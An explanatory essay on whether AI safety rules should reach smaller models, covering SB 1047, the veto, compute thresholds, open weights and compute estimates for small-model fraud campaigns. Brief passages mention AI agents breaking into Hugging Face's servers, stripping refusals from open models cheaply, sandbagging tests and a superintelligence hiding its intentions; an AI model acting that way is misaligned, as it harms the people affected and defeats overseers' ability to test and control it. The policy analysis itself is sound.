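# Should AI safety concern extend to smaller, less capable models?

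## What the dispute is about and what "small" means

An AI model is a computer program that has learned patterns from data and uses them to produce text, images, computer code or predictions. Most laws that aim to prevent disasters from such models apply only to the largest and most expensive ones. Critics say that smaller models can also do serious harm, and that a law covering only the largest may lead the public to think the problem has been dealt with. Supporters of the narrow approach expect the most advanced systems to pose the greatest dangers and want the rules to start there.

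The dispute became prominent in California in 2024. The state Legislature passed Senate Bill 1047 (SB 1047) at the end of August, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. In his veto message, Newsom made the case against size-based rules in two sentences.

### What SB 1047 covered

The final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) put its main duties on the developers of "covered models". A model was covered if its training took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations and that computing cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices. Fine-tuning a covered model, which means training it further on new data, created a new covered model if it took at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. The bill also applied to "derivatives", including plain copies and copies combined with other software. The definitions included fine-tuned copies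 only if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million, though the original developer had to test for the risks of later modification.

The bill defined "critical harm" as mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure; casualties or damage on the same scale from a model that acted with little human oversight in a way that would be a crime for a person; or other harm of comparable severity. It excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably get elsewhere. In most cases, the bill would therefore not have covered a wave of voice-cloning fraud or fake sexual images, whatever the size of the model.

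Before training began, a developer had to protect the model against theft and misuse, build in a way to shut down every copy under its control, and write a safety and security protocol describing how it would test for critical harm. It had to publish the protocol, redacted where necessary. Before release, it had to carry out those tests, and it could not release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. From 2026, an outside auditor would check compliance every year. A developer had 72 hours to report a safety incident to the state's Attorney General. For a first violation that caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, the Attorney General could seek a penalty of up to 10 percent of the cost of the training compute, and up to 30 percent for later ones.

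The narrow scope was deliberate. In its analysis of a June draft, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) described the target as models "so advanced that they are not yet known to exist". The Senate Judiciary Committee recorded that an earlier draft could also cover a model based on a reasonable expectation about it, rather than the 10^26 operations threshold. By June, the bill had dropped that alternative and added the $100 million condition. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024) explains the cost condition by the falling price of computing, which would eventually have brought smaller companies over a threshold based on operations alone. The campaign for the bill promoted the exemption, claiming on its page *What does SB 1047 do and why is it needed?* that most AI start-ups would have little or no new duty.

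From 2027, a state agency could have changed the compute threshold each year with the approval of a new Board of Frontier Models. Apart from adjustments for inflation, only the Legislature could have changed the $100 million condition.

### The veto message

In the message, Newsom (2024) described the central issue as whether to set a threshold based on cost and computation or to evaluate a system's actual risks regardless of either. He made two claims that the rest of the debate has to address. The first was that smaller, specialized models "may emerge as equally or even more dangerous" than the models the bill covered. The second was that the bill, by looking only at the most expensive and largest models, "could give the public a false sense of security" about control of a fast-moving technology.

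Both sentences describe what may happen. Newsom named no small model that had come close to causing a critical harm, and he cited no survey of what Californians believed about the bill. He also objected that the bill ignored whether a system worked in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or used sensitive data, while it applied strict standards to the most basic functions of a large system. That objection is about how systems are used, so it would stand even if every small model were harmless. He agreed with the bill's author that California could not wait for a catastrophe before it acted, so he was not rejecting safety rules as such.

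### How a model gets its size

A model's parameters are the numbers that training adjusts and that determine how it turns an input into an output. During training, a language model processes a huge body of text in small pieces called tokens, each a word or part of a word. It predicts the next token, and an algorithm slightly adjusts the parameters to improve its predictions. The number of parameters largely determines what hardware the finished model needs. At two bytes per parameter, a model with 30 billion parameters takes up about 60 gigabytes of memory. Compressing each parameter to half a byte reduces that to about 15 gigabytes, which fits on a top gaming graphics card.

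Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations that training uses, counted in floating-point operations, or FLOP. Sexton (2026), in *What Are Frontier AI Models?*, compares it to the number of times the beads on an abacus move in the course of a calculation. For language models there is a common rule of thumb:

FLOP = 6 × parameters × training tokens

The 6 is the approximate number of operations the computer performs per parameter for each token. It takes about two to make a prediction, one multiplication and one addition, and about four more to work out how to correct the parameters.

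For a model with 30 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens of text, the rule gives 6 × (30 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12), or about 2.7 × 10^24 FLOP. That is about 1/37 of the SB 1047 threshold. A developer would have to train a model of the same size on about 556 trillion tokens to reach the threshold.

Parameter count and compute also don't always rise together. Some models use only part of their parameters, the active ones, for each token, and the formula counts only those. A model with a trillion parameters, 30 billion of them active, would need the same 2.7 × 10^24 FLOP to train on 15 trillion tokens. But at two bytes per parameter, it would take up about 2,000 gigabytes of memory, far more than any home computer has.

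The rule covers only the long first stage of training. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) finds that recent gains have come increasingly from work after that stage and from extra computing during use, when a model writes out intermediate steps before it answers. A count of training operations does not include the computing done during use.

Further training can also transfer abilities between models. In distillation, a "student" model learns to imitate the outputs of a more powerful "teacher". Bengio and colleagues report that some researchers have fine-tuned highly capable models on as few as 1,000 examples from leading systems. Distillation can spread abilities to cheaper models even when the developer keeps the teacher's parameters secret, but it cannot push the best abilities higher, because it needs a teacher that already has them.

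Access matters as much as size. An open-weight model is one whose parameters anyone can download ("weights" are the bulk of the parameters), and nobody can recall them once they are released. The developer of a closed model keeps it on its own computers and can watch how people use it. Safeguards are the measures that stop a model from giving harmful help. They include refusals that the model learns in training and filters on the company's service. Someone who downloads an open-weight model avoids the filters and can train the refusals away. According to Brookings, removing the refusals from the leading open models of 2024 cost less than $2.50 and took 45 minutes.

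### What people mean by "small"

Official definitions use different measures. NTIA, the US government's telecommunications agency, used a definition of powerful models whose criteria included "tens of billions of parameters". SB 1047 used computing operations and dollar cost. Bengio and colleagues use "frontier" to mean particularly capable AI and give no figure. In public argument, "small" can mean few parameters, little training compute, low general ability, a narrow purpose or a small company, and a model can be small in only one of these ways.

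A model with few parameters is cheap to run. From here on, unless otherwise specified, "small model" means one that runs on a consumer computer or a few server chips, with 30 billion parameters as a rough upper limit. Small models can still be capable. The research organisation Epoch AI estimated that models able to run on one gaming card costing under $2,500 match the performance of the best models from 6 to 12 months earlier. It added that the real lag may be somewhat longer, because developers of small open models are more likely to tune them to particular tests. Large models can also be weak by current standards. GPT-3, which OpenAI presented in 2020, has 175 billion parameters but is far less capable than models that fit on a gaming card today.

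A modest amount of training compute is an even less certain sign of weakness. In June 2024 no known model, including the best on the market, was large enough to meet the definition in SB 1047. The largest training runs probably passed 10^26 FLOP in 2025, according to *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, a summary of that report on the legal blog Inside Privacy. The compute needed for a given ability also changes. According to Sytsma (2026), in *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation*, the cost of reproducing an ability tends to fall once someone has demonstrated it at the frontier, because hardware improves, methods become more efficient and knowledge spreads. A fixed compute threshold therefore marks a different level of ability each year.

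A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, so a model can lose that status without changing. Sexton counted seven frontier models in May 2026. People who call a model small because it trails those seven are describing its rank, and a model can fall in rank while remaining good enough to help with a fraud or a cyberattack.

Newsom's phrase "smaller, specialized models" combines size and purpose, which have no necessary connection. AlphaFold 3 and Evo 2 work on biological molecules. They are no use for writing a business letter, and their importance in biology doesn't come from general ability. A specialised model may be cheap, but a narrow purpose doesn't limit its parameter count or training compute. Calling these two systems specialised is also debatable. Bengio and colleagues define narrow AI as AI that does one task or a few very similar ones, such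 as playing chess, and they class both systems as general-purpose because scientists can adapt them to a variety of tasks.

Company size is also separate from model size. In its report on the veto, Michigan Public (2024) paraphrased Newsom as saying that "smaller upstarts" could prove just as disruptive, but the sentence it then quoted is about models. Very large companies make small models, such as Microsoft's Phi-3-medium, which is in the data behind Epoch AI's estimate, and a start-up can download a very large model and build on it. Confusing the two matters for policy because extending safety rules to small models would fall partly on some of the richest firms in the world, and exempting small firms would leave out some powerful models.

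Open models can be large, although people also often confuse openness with smallness, perhaps because so many small models are open. Z.AI, a Chinese developer, has released a model with a trillion parameters for anyone to download. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), which Z.AI co-published, points out that running and fine-tuning the largest open-weight models takes substantial computing and expertise. It concludes that, for those models, the risk that openness helps malicious users is concentrated among people with ample resources. A small open-weight model removes that obstacle as well, so many more people could use it for whatever harm it can help with.

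### Risk, priority and message

The dispute contains three separate questions, and answering one does not settle the others. One is the empirical question of whether smaller models pose a serious risk. The answer depends on what they can do, who has used them to do harm, and how quickly they gain abilities that only frontier models had before. It has to be worked out separately for each kind of harm, because a model that can mass-produce scams may be useless for attacking a power grid.

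Whether small models deserve policy priority is a question about how to use legislators' limited time, regulators' limited staff, and the money and expertise that tests require. Someone may accept that small models are dangerous and still want the first rules to apply to a few large developers, because those developers are easier to find and supervise, or because their models could do more harm in the worst case. SB 1047 roughly followed this approach. Its whistleblower clause protected employees of covered developers who reported an unreasonable risk of critical harm from any AI model, including one below the bill's thresholds, but the duties to test and audit applied only to models above them.

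The claim that a law for large models creates a "false sense of security" depends partly on the evidence about risk, because the security is false only if a real danger remains outside the law. The claim also requires that the law make people feel safer than they are, or make officials less willing to address the remaining danger, and testing models can't establish either effect. Warning about a false sense of security may also persuade people that the law should cover more, or that a partial law is worse than none. In September 2024, this warning accompanied the veto of SB 1047, which left California without the bill's duties for models of any size.

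## The arguments over where safety effort should go

Researchers published most of the arguments behind the California dispute in the year before the veto, and they disagreed about less than the politicians did. They argued about which models a regulator with limited staff should look at first and what should happen to the rest. Few claimed that the size of a training run measures danger well, or that small models are harmless.

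### Training compute as a first filter

A regulator has to choose which models to examine before anyone knows what those models can do. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) argue that training compute is the best available measure for that first choice. Their argument concerns general-purpose models that could harm society on a large scale.

Heim and Koessler link training compute to risk in three steps. More compute reduces a model's errors at the task it trains on, such as predicting the next token, and does so regularly enough that researchers speak of "scaling laws". A model that makes fewer errors usually has more abilities. A model with more abilities can do more damage if misused, and more people come to depend on it, so its mistakes do more harm. Each step holds only roughly, as Heim and Koessler accept, and they call compute "a very crude proxy for risk".

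Heim and Koessler prefer training compute to more accurate measures for practical reasons. A developer plans the model's design and the amount of data before training starts, so it can estimate the compute in advance. A regulator can then require protection against theft during training, whereas a test for dangerous abilities can't be run until there is a model to test. The company that rents out the chips can confirm how much compute a developer used without seeing the model's design or its data. Heim and Koessler also think that compute is hard to fake, because using less of it produces a weaker model if the methods stay the same. If a law relied on a test score instead, a developer could train a model to do badly on that test while keeping the underlying ability.

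Compute also costs money, so a high enough threshold exempts small firms and universities. Heim and Koessler estimate that the chips for a run of 10^25 operations cost about $7 million, and those for 10^26 about $70 million. These estimates assume low rental prices and exclude staff.

In Heim and Koessler's scheme, a developer whose model crosses the compute threshold would notify the regulator and test the model, and the results would determine which safeguards it needs. The developer could later drop precautions that turned out to be unnecessary. The US Environmental Protection Agency similarly begins an ecological risk assessment by checking whether a contaminant exceeds a set concentration, and investigates further only if it does. Developers of models below the threshold would still have to follow copyright and privacy rules for all general-purpose models, rules for particular uses,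 and ordinary criminal and liability law. Heim and Koessler write that most requirements should not depend on training compute.

Resistance to evasion now looks like the weakest of these advantages. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) lists distillation and the reuse of existing models as ways to reach comparable abilities with much less compute, possibly below any legal threshold. Heim and Koessler regard gains in efficiency as ordinary progress rather than evasion, but either way the regulator faces a capable model below the threshold. A threshold may even encourage developers to build such models. Hyperdimensional's *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective* argues that start-ups, academics and Chinese companies cut off from the best chips already have strong reasons to economise on compute, and that a threshold gives developers another.

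Training-compute thresholds also miss the computing done while a model is in use. Heim and Koessler knew that techniques applied after the main training run could improve a model as much as 5 to 20 times more training compute would, but they expected the gain to be too limited to let a model skip several generations. Since then, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* found, recent gains have come increasingly from these later stages. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) warns that a model below the threshold might match one above it if its user spends enough on computing. But it adds that the gains tend to flatten out, and that a model at the level of GPT-4 might be unable to make good use of 100,000 times its normal computing. Counting computing during use toward the threshold would be awkward, since the total would depend on how each customer ran the model.

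The threshold also has to change over time. In 2024, Heim and Koessler placed the frontier between 10^25 and 10^26 operations. The largest training runs probably passed 10^26 the following year, which would mean that a threshold meant for future models soon applied to existing ones. Improving methods are a reason to lower the threshold, but lowering it covers more small developers, and raising it exempts more capable models. Heim and Koessler acknowledge this dilemma and want regulators to reconsider the threshold at least every couple of months.

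### Why the frontier might come first

To justify starting with the largest models, there must be a reason to expect new dangers there, as well as a convenient measure. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, from the time of GPT-4, argues that an ability such as designing a biological weapon would probably appear first in the leading companies' models. The leading language models had consistently been those with the most training compute, and these companies were still betting on scale.

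Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, turn this idea into a small formal model. A developer invests i dollars in training compute and gets a model with performance p:

p = f_a(f_h(i))

The function f_h converts dollars into operations and improves as chips get cheaper. The function f_a converts operations into performance and improves as researchers find better training methods. As these functions improve, the same performance costs less, so more people can afford it, which Pilz and colleagues call the access effect. The same money also buys better performance, which they call the performance effect.

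Suppose a model gains some dangerous ability once its performance passes a certain level. At first, nobody can afford to train such a model. Then a very large company can, later a medium-sized firm, and eventually an individual. By then, the large company has moved on to models with further abilities that nobody else has. Falling costs spread the old danger while helping to create the next one, which gives some support to both sides of the dispute.

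The paper's figures for image recognition suggest how quickly training costs could fall. The compute needed for a fixed accuracy halved about every nine months between 2012 and 2022, and the compute that a dollar buys doubled about every two years. Together, those rates cut the cost of the same performance by a factor of about 12.7 every two years. A model that cost $100 million to train would cost about $8 million after two years, $620,000 after four and $49,000 after six. Language models may not follow the same rates.

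Frontier-first advocates hope to use the interval before a danger spreads. If a large developer discovers that its model can find serious flaws in software, it can warn the government and use the model to repair the flaws before weaker models can exploit them. If the danger is biological, governments can require companies that make synthetic DNA to check their orders. Pilz and colleagues conclude that oversight of the largest investors can address the most severe risks "at least for a time".

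The time to prepare before others gain a dangerous ability may be short, or there may be none. A developer that doesn't test for an ability won't know its model has it, and so can't warn anyone. If the developer releases the model's parameters or a thief steals them, anyone with the hardware to run the model gains the ability at once. A warning also helps only where defence is possible. Pilz and colleagues observe that even a very capable protein model might fail to find a cure for a toxin designed with a weaker one.

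Their model also allows for dangers that don't begin at the frontier. Some may first arise in specialised models. AlphaFold, a predecessor of the AlphaFold 3 mentioned above, needed only about 10^20 operations, a thousandth of what GPT-3 needed. In other fields, performance reaches a ceiling, after which further improvement makes little practical difference and smaller developers catch up. Pilz and colleagues give handwritten digit recognition as an example. Voice fraud may be another, because once a cloned voice can fool a relative, a better one is of little extra use to the criminal. The frontier-first argument is therefore weak for crimes that need only abilities that are already common, though it is strong for abilities that no model has yet.

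### Hooker's case against fixed thresholds

Hooker (2024), in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, calls current compute thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". She mainly argues that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly. When she wrote the essay, she led the research arm of Cohere, an AI company.

Much of Hooker's evidence concerns small models that outperform large ones. Llama-3 8B, with 8 billion parameters, easily beats Falcon 180B, with 180 billion, and Aya 23 8B beats BLOOM, with 176 billion. On a public leaderboard for open models, the best score among models with up to 13 billion parameters rose from about 39 percent to 77 percent in two years. She attributes such gains to cleaner data, distillation, better training after the first stage and access to outside documents or tools, most of which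 add little or nothing to the count of training operations.

These comparisons are good evidence that methods improve, which Heim and Koessler accept, but weaker evidence that compute has stopped mattering among models of the same date. They measure models by parameters, while the laws use training operations. By the rule of thumb given earlier, a model with 8 billion parameters uses as much training compute as one with 176 billion if its developer trains it on 22 times as much text. The comparisons also tend to be between a newer small model and an older large one.

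Hooker's argument that compute doesn't reliably predict a model's abilities is harder to answer. Researchers use scaling laws to forecast how well a model will predict text, but these laws are much less reliable for forecasting when it will gain a particular ability, and they are often based on fewer than 100 models. Coding skill has risen fairly predictably with compute, while other abilities have risen erratically. Nobody could therefore say what new danger begins at 10^25 or 10^26 operations, and Hooker notes that no government had explained why it chose its threshold.

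This uncertainty undermines any confidence that models below the compute threshold are safe, without making larger models less worrying. If nobody can predict what more compute will bring, people know least about the largest new model, and Heim and Koessler give that as a reason to test it.

The measure also doesn't reflect how a developer finishes its model, so two models with the same training compute fall in the same tier even if only one has had safety training. The thresholds themselves can be arbitrary. President Biden's executive order on AI set a lower threshold for models trained mainly on biological sequences, and one protein model exceeded it sixfold without presenting a clearly different risk. A developer could avoid the lower threshold by keeping biological sequences below half of its training data.

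Hooker would replace the fixed number with a cutoff that changes each year. Regulators would rank models annually on an index of several risk measures, with compute as at most one of them, and examine the top 5 to 10 percent. They could rank general-purpose and specialised models separately. Regulators would then examine some models every year, including models already in use, and their staff would gain experience.

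A percentage only makes sense once someone has decided which models to count. Krikorian (2026), in *Is Open-Source AI Really the Dangerous Path?*, writes that Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, hosts two million open models, so the top 5 percent would be 100,000. Hooker bases her percentage on annual reports from developers, so who must report would matter as much as the percentage. Her index would also require regulators to measure every model's performance before ranking it. Heim and Koessler want a first filter that is cheap and works before training begins, and performance tests meet neither condition.

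The two positions are fairly close. Neither treats compute as a sufficient measure of risk. Heim and Koessler cite Hooker when they call compute a crude measure, though they say her essay lacks nuance about what thresholds are for. They disagree about models below the threshold, which Heim and Koessler would leave to other laws. Hooker expects some of these models to need an audit that a fixed threshold would let them avoid. Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds*, a policy primer that draws on her essay, adds the concern that thresholds could divert AI safety workers from near-term risks. Cohere builds models, so it has an interest in where regulators set thresholds.

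### The use of a model

Another objection is that harm depends on how people use a model. Hooker points out that real products often pass information through several models in turn and connect them to search engines and other tools. The individual models may not be powerful, and a threshold applied to each one separately would ignore the combination.

Heim and Koessler agree that size is the wrong test for many harms. A program that ranks job applicants can discriminate regardless of how much compute went into training it. They want rules against discrimination in hiring, education and public services to apply to how a model is used, in addition to any rules for the model itself. This is close to Newsom's complaint that SB 1047 ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting.

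The argument supports rules for small models, though not necessarily the ones frontier developers face. A bank that uses a small model to assess loan applications is easy to find, knows what it uses the model for, and already answers to a regulator. The regulator can ask whether the bank treats applicants fairly and doesn't need to test what the model knows about biological weapons.

Rules on how models are used work less well against people who intend to break the law. Someone who runs an open-weight model at home to commit fraud will not submit a risk assessment. The state can punish such people afterwards, or control something else that a crime requires, such as the laboratory equipment and synthetic DNA that Pilz and colleagues mention. But some crimes require no such materials. In his talk *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*, the researcher Stephen Casper cites the Internet Watch Foundation,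 a charity that works against child sexual abuse images. It has found that offenders who generate such images prefer open models because they can run them offline on their own devices, with little chance of detection.

A general-purpose frontier model has too many possible uses for anyone to list in advance, and some of the feared dangers involve the system acting in ways its users never intended. These are reasons to test the model itself as well as its uses.

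### Treaty limits far below the frontier

Some of the people most worried about the frontier propose limits that would reach quite small models. The Technical Governance Team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian research group, has drafted *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). Superintelligence means AI that far exceeds human abilities. The draft sets three limits:

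- Nobody may train a model with more than 10^24 FLOP.
- Nobody may use more than 10^23 FLOP for further training of a model that existed before the agreement.
- Training runs from 10^22 FLOP upwards come under monitoring.

A run of 10^22 FLOP takes about a week on 16 H100s, a type of data-centre chip made by Nvidia. The same chips would need almost two years to reach the ban at 10^24, which is a hundredth of the threshold in SB 1047. The ban would have made it illegal to train DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the state of the art in August 2025, which took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP. It would also prohibit training the 30-billion-parameter model in the earlier example, unless the developer stopped at about 5.6 trillion tokens instead of 15 trillion.

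The draft covers such models because nobody can confidently predict what a new AI will be able to do before it is trained, and because training methods keep improving, so the same compute produces more capable models. This argument does not depend on such models being dangerous today. If the compute needed for a given ability halved every nine months, as it did in image recognition, a hundredfold safety margin would last about five years. The draft therefore also restricts research into better training methods and allows the thresholds to be changed later.

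Other proposals set different limits. *Taking control* (2023) also starts with a moratorium above 10^24 FLOP and argues that the vast majority of AI development uses far less. It would exempt research in a secure international institution. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) describes a proposal by Bilge to reserve models above 10^23 FLOP for a joint international laboratory, with a further limit at 2.5 × 10^25. Such large differences suggest that people know little about where a safe limit lies.

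These proposals cover smaller models for a different reason from Newsom's. They are meant to block a path to superintelligence, and they would do little about fraud or fake images from models that people already have. MIRI's draft acknowledges that governments cannot stop people from using open-weight models that are already public. It would stop only modifications above its limit of 10^23 FLOP, and fine-tuning a model to remove its refusals takes far less compute than that.

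### Safety groups and open weights

Many small models have open weights, but most groups that fear an AI catastrophe have stayed "quietly neutral" on open release, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights*, a 2026 essay on a blog close to those groups. Its author knows of no group that has made the issue central to its work, though he says he may have missed one. A few groups have proposed policies that would rule out open weights, and they present this as a side effect.

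The essay defends neutrality on two grounds. One is that the best open-weight models trail the closed frontier by about six months. If the closed models are under control, their developers will have that long to prepare for dangers from the open ones. (At present, the author adds, nobody knows how to keep either kind under control.)

He also argues that governments dislike paying to prevent a disaster but act quickly after the first small one. Campaigners should therefore use their limited influence on dangers where acting after the first disaster would be too late. He includes a takeover by a superintelligent AI, because the AI would hide its intentions until it was ready. He excludes criminal hacking because he thinks the government would step in after some billions of dollars of damage. He expects governments to respond to bioterrorism in time too. The median non-state attack on Wikipedia's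 list killed nobody, and he expects AI to make attacks twice as effective before it makes them a thousand times as effective. He thinks the first AI-assisted attack to kill a couple of people would therefore lead to a ban.

He also states the main objection to this, which is that biological attacks are so rare, and AI improves so fast, that there may be no small attack first to serve as a warning. He replies that AI will probably make attacks more frequent as well as more deadly, and that hacking alone will get the public's attention.

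The median is a poor guide because the fear is of a rare attack that kills very many people. A ban would also come too late for the model used in the first attack, because copies would stay in circulation. Waiting makes more sense if each generation of models is only slightly more dangerous than the last.

Some people who want to slow frontier development even see a benefit in open-weight models that are slightly behind the frontier. They think these models might cause smaller disasters that alert the world to the danger, and they expect the US government to stop open releases before the models threaten human survival. They think the urgent problem is at the leading laboratories, where recent incidents have shown that both the models' behaviour and the safeguards around them fall short.

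Other writers in the same circles think this underrates open models. *It Is Untenable That Near-Future AI Scenario Models Like “AI 2027” Don’t Include Open Source AI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, criticises a well-known forecast for leaving them out. In one version of the forecast, the leading laboratories slow down at the end. That might reduce the risk that they lose control of their systems, but it would not necessarily reduce catastrophic risks that require less capable models. In *AI #179 Part 2*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (writing as thezvi) makes a similar point about legislation, arguing that a bill cannot deal with catastrophic risks if it lets anyone publish any model as long as it is open. Casper argues that taking AI safety seriously means taking the risks of open-weight models seriously.

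In July 2026, more than 70 technology companies signed a letter asking policymakers not to prohibit open weights, according to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*. They argued that defenders need models as capable as the attackers' models. Hugging Face had recently used open-weight models to investigate a break-in to its servers by OpenAI's agents, because the safeguards on advanced closed models misclassified the investigation as an attack. Krikorian, the chief technology officer of Mozilla, which signed the letter, adds that a company can cut off only its own customers.

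Anthropic did not sign. Its chief executive also rejects a ban on open weights, according to Hindustan Times' *Don’t close the doors on open-weight AI*, and prefers chip controls, mandatory safety tests and action against unauthorised distillation. The newspaper observes that these measures favour companies that already own the computing power, and that some signatories also have commercial motives.

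The argument about open weights overlaps only partly with the argument about small models, because open models can be very large. A government could restrict the release of the largest models without restricting any small ones. The six-month estimate describes the best open-weight models, many of which are large, so it is weak evidence about models that fit on a laptop.

### A hypothetical budget

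Part of the case for starting with frontier models is that there are few of them. A simple calculation shows how much this matters, though all its figures are hypothetical except Krikorian's count of two million open models.

Suppose a thorough safety review costs $1 million per model. Reviewing 50 frontier models would cost $50 million, while reviewing only 1 percent of the two million open models, or 20,000 models, would cost $20 billion. A regulator with $50 million would reduce more risk by reviewing frontier models unless a randomly chosen open model were about as dangerous as a frontier one, which few people believe.

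The conclusion depends heavily on the price of a review:

| Hypothetical programme | Models | Cost per model | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full review of frontier models | 50 | $1 million | $50 million |
| Full review of 1% of open models | 20,000 | $1 million | $20 billion |
| Short review of the same 1% | 20,000 | $2,500 | $50 million |
| Automated screening of all open models | 2 million | $25 | $50 million |

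If an automated test cost $25 per model, the regulator could screen every open model for the price of reviewing the frontier. But the test would also have to be accurate. If it wrongly flagged 1 percent of harmless models, full reviews of those roughly 20,000 models would again cost $20 billion. A cheap intermediate check would help. Screening all two million models at $10 each would cost $20 million, checking 20,000 of them more closely at $500 each would cost $10 million, and fully reviewing the 20 most worrying would cost another $20 million. The total would be $50 million, which doesn't account for dangerous models that the first test misses.

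The regulator could also choose models more carefully than by picking 20,000 at random, since a few popular ones account for much of the use and many others are modified copies. If most of the dangerous copies came from 100 original models, full reviews of those originals would cost $100 million. Someone would still have to check whether a modification had added a new danger or removed the safeguards.

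Remedies aimed at uses change the calculation more, because their cost does not grow with the number of models. Suppose 500 companies sell synthetic DNA and each spends $100,000 a year checking orders. The total is again $50 million, and the checks would apply whether a customer had help from a frontier model, a small model or no model. For that danger, it may be a mistake to focus on which models to review first. Fake sexual images made on a home computer have no comparable supplier to check.

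The value of a review also depends on what it can prevent. A $1 million review covers its cost if it has a 1 in 1,000 chance of preventing $1 billion of damage, while a $25 test needs only a 1 in 40 million chance. But either one prevents damage only if somebody can act on the result. A developer can delay a closed model that fails, or add safeguards to it. If an open-weight model fails a test after its public release, people can do little more than warn potential victims.

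## How fast abilities reach smaller models

The effectiveness of a frontier-first policy depends partly on how long only frontier models have a new ability. Researchers have measured how quickly the model size needed for a given test score shrinks, how many months open-weight models trail closed ones, and how fast the training compute needed for a given ability falls. These measurements are easy to confuse, and several of the best-known figures cover open-weight models of any size, not just small ones.

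### Smaller models for the same score

In *Small models, big threats*, Puri (2026) studied more than 5,000 open models on a public Hugging Face leaderboard, which gives each model an average score from six tests of skills such as mathematics, reasoning and following instructions. For each date, Puri took all the models that had passed a given score and found the size that separated the smallest quarter from the rest. For a score of 35 percent, that size fell about tenfold in a year. Puri found similar trends when analyzing each test separately.

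More people can run a model if it is a tenth the size. Without compression, a model with 70 billion parameters needs 140 gigabytes of memory, which is more than any gaming graphics card has. A model with 7 billion parameters needs 14 gigabytes and fits on a good one.

The paper is dated 30 January 2026, but the data are older. Puri gives no end date for them, and the paper's web references date from May 2025, so the year in question probably ended around then. The best score on the leaderboard at the time was 52 percent, which makes 35 percent a middling result even among open models. The leaderboard included no closed models, so we can't infer from the tenfold figure how soon a small model matches the frontier.

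Puri warns that a model with a high score may not be useful, because many researchers suspect developers of tuning their models to the tests. The dates are also approximate. Puri dated each model by the first upload of a settings file, so if a developer later improved a model under the same name, the ability would look older than it was. Puri expects few such cases but did not count them.

The result also depends on which models are counted. If hobbyists upload hundreds of modified copies of one good small model, the size cutoff for the smallest quarter falls, even though nobody has reached the score with a smaller model. The direction of the trend is hardly in doubt, since Puri also found that Meta's Llama models improved within every size class, but the exact factor of ten is less certain.

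Using a model has also become cheaper. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates that, for frontier models, the price of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen by a factor of five to ten each year. Part of that drop comes from market forces and better chips, so it doesn't measure how much models have shrunk.

A smaller model does not necessarily take less compute to train, because its developer may train it on more text. According to Epoch AI's research list *Open-weight models*, training data per active parameter in open-weight language models has grown 3.1-fold a year since 2022.

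### Computing power for fraud and disinformation

In the same paper, Puri also estimated how much computing a criminal or propagandist would need to run a harmful campaign with small models. To keep the scale realistic, Puri started from past cases, including an email fraud against a company, an app that made fake nude images, and a network of automated accounts that posted about 65,000 messages around the Brexit referendum.

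Puri divided each campaign into the texts, images and sounds that a model would have to produce, and measured the computing that small models use for each. Dividing the total by the time available gave the speed of chip required:

speed = total operations ÷ time available

Many details, such as message length and model size, were uncertain, so Puri ran the calculation many times with different values. Puri then widened the resulting range by a factor of ten in each direction to allow for extra steps or more efficient software.

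Most of the estimates fit within the limits of one older Nvidia data-centre chip or a high-end Apple desktop chip. Ten of the Nvidia chips would exceed even the highest estimate for every campaign. Puri puts their second-hand price in the thousands of dollars. US export controls did not cover either chip.

These results depend on the assumption that models with fewer than 30 billion parameters can do the work well enough. Puri cites experiments on persuasion and on fake faces and voices, but accepts that the point is "not totally proven". If small models can't do it yet, Puri expects they soon will, given how fast their leaderboard scores have improved. That inference is weak because the leaderboard tests measure skills like mathematics, not the ability to deceive someone.

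The study also measures only one of the things a campaign requires. The email fraud scenario, for example, assumes that the attacker already controls the company accounts that send the messages. Some of the historical campaigns predate modern language models. Cheap computing may make such campaigns easier to repeat, but the simulation can't show how many more people would attempt them or how many victims would believe the messages.

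Puri then considers whether governments could stop the campaigns by lowering the limits on access to computing, and compares the campaigns' computing needs with those of five ordinary uses of AI. Puri concludes that every ordinary use needs more computing than any of the campaigns, but the paper's figures support only a weaker claim. The first row below applies the rule of two operations per parameter per token to Puri's assumptions about the disinformation campaign, without the tenfold margins. The other rows are Puri's estimates.

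| Work | Operations, in trillions |
|---|---|
| Disinformation campaign | 10,000 to 600,000 |
| Transcribing a day of calls at a 20-seat call centre | 10 to 100 |
| Screening a day of email at a firm of 1,000 people | 100 to 1,000 |
| Recognising objects during four hours of driving | 10,000 to 100,000 |
| Predicting the structures of 559 proteins | 100,000 to 1 million |
| Training a recommendation engine once | 1 million to 10 million |

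Only the recommendation engine clearly needs more computation than the campaign. The driving and protein estimates overlap with the campaign's range, and the two office tasks need less. The estimate for one office task is too low because the paper multiplies 1,000 employees by 100 emails each and 100 tokens per email, and gets 800,000 tokens instead of 10 million. The corrected estimate would be around 10,000 trillion operations, at the bottom of the campaign's range.

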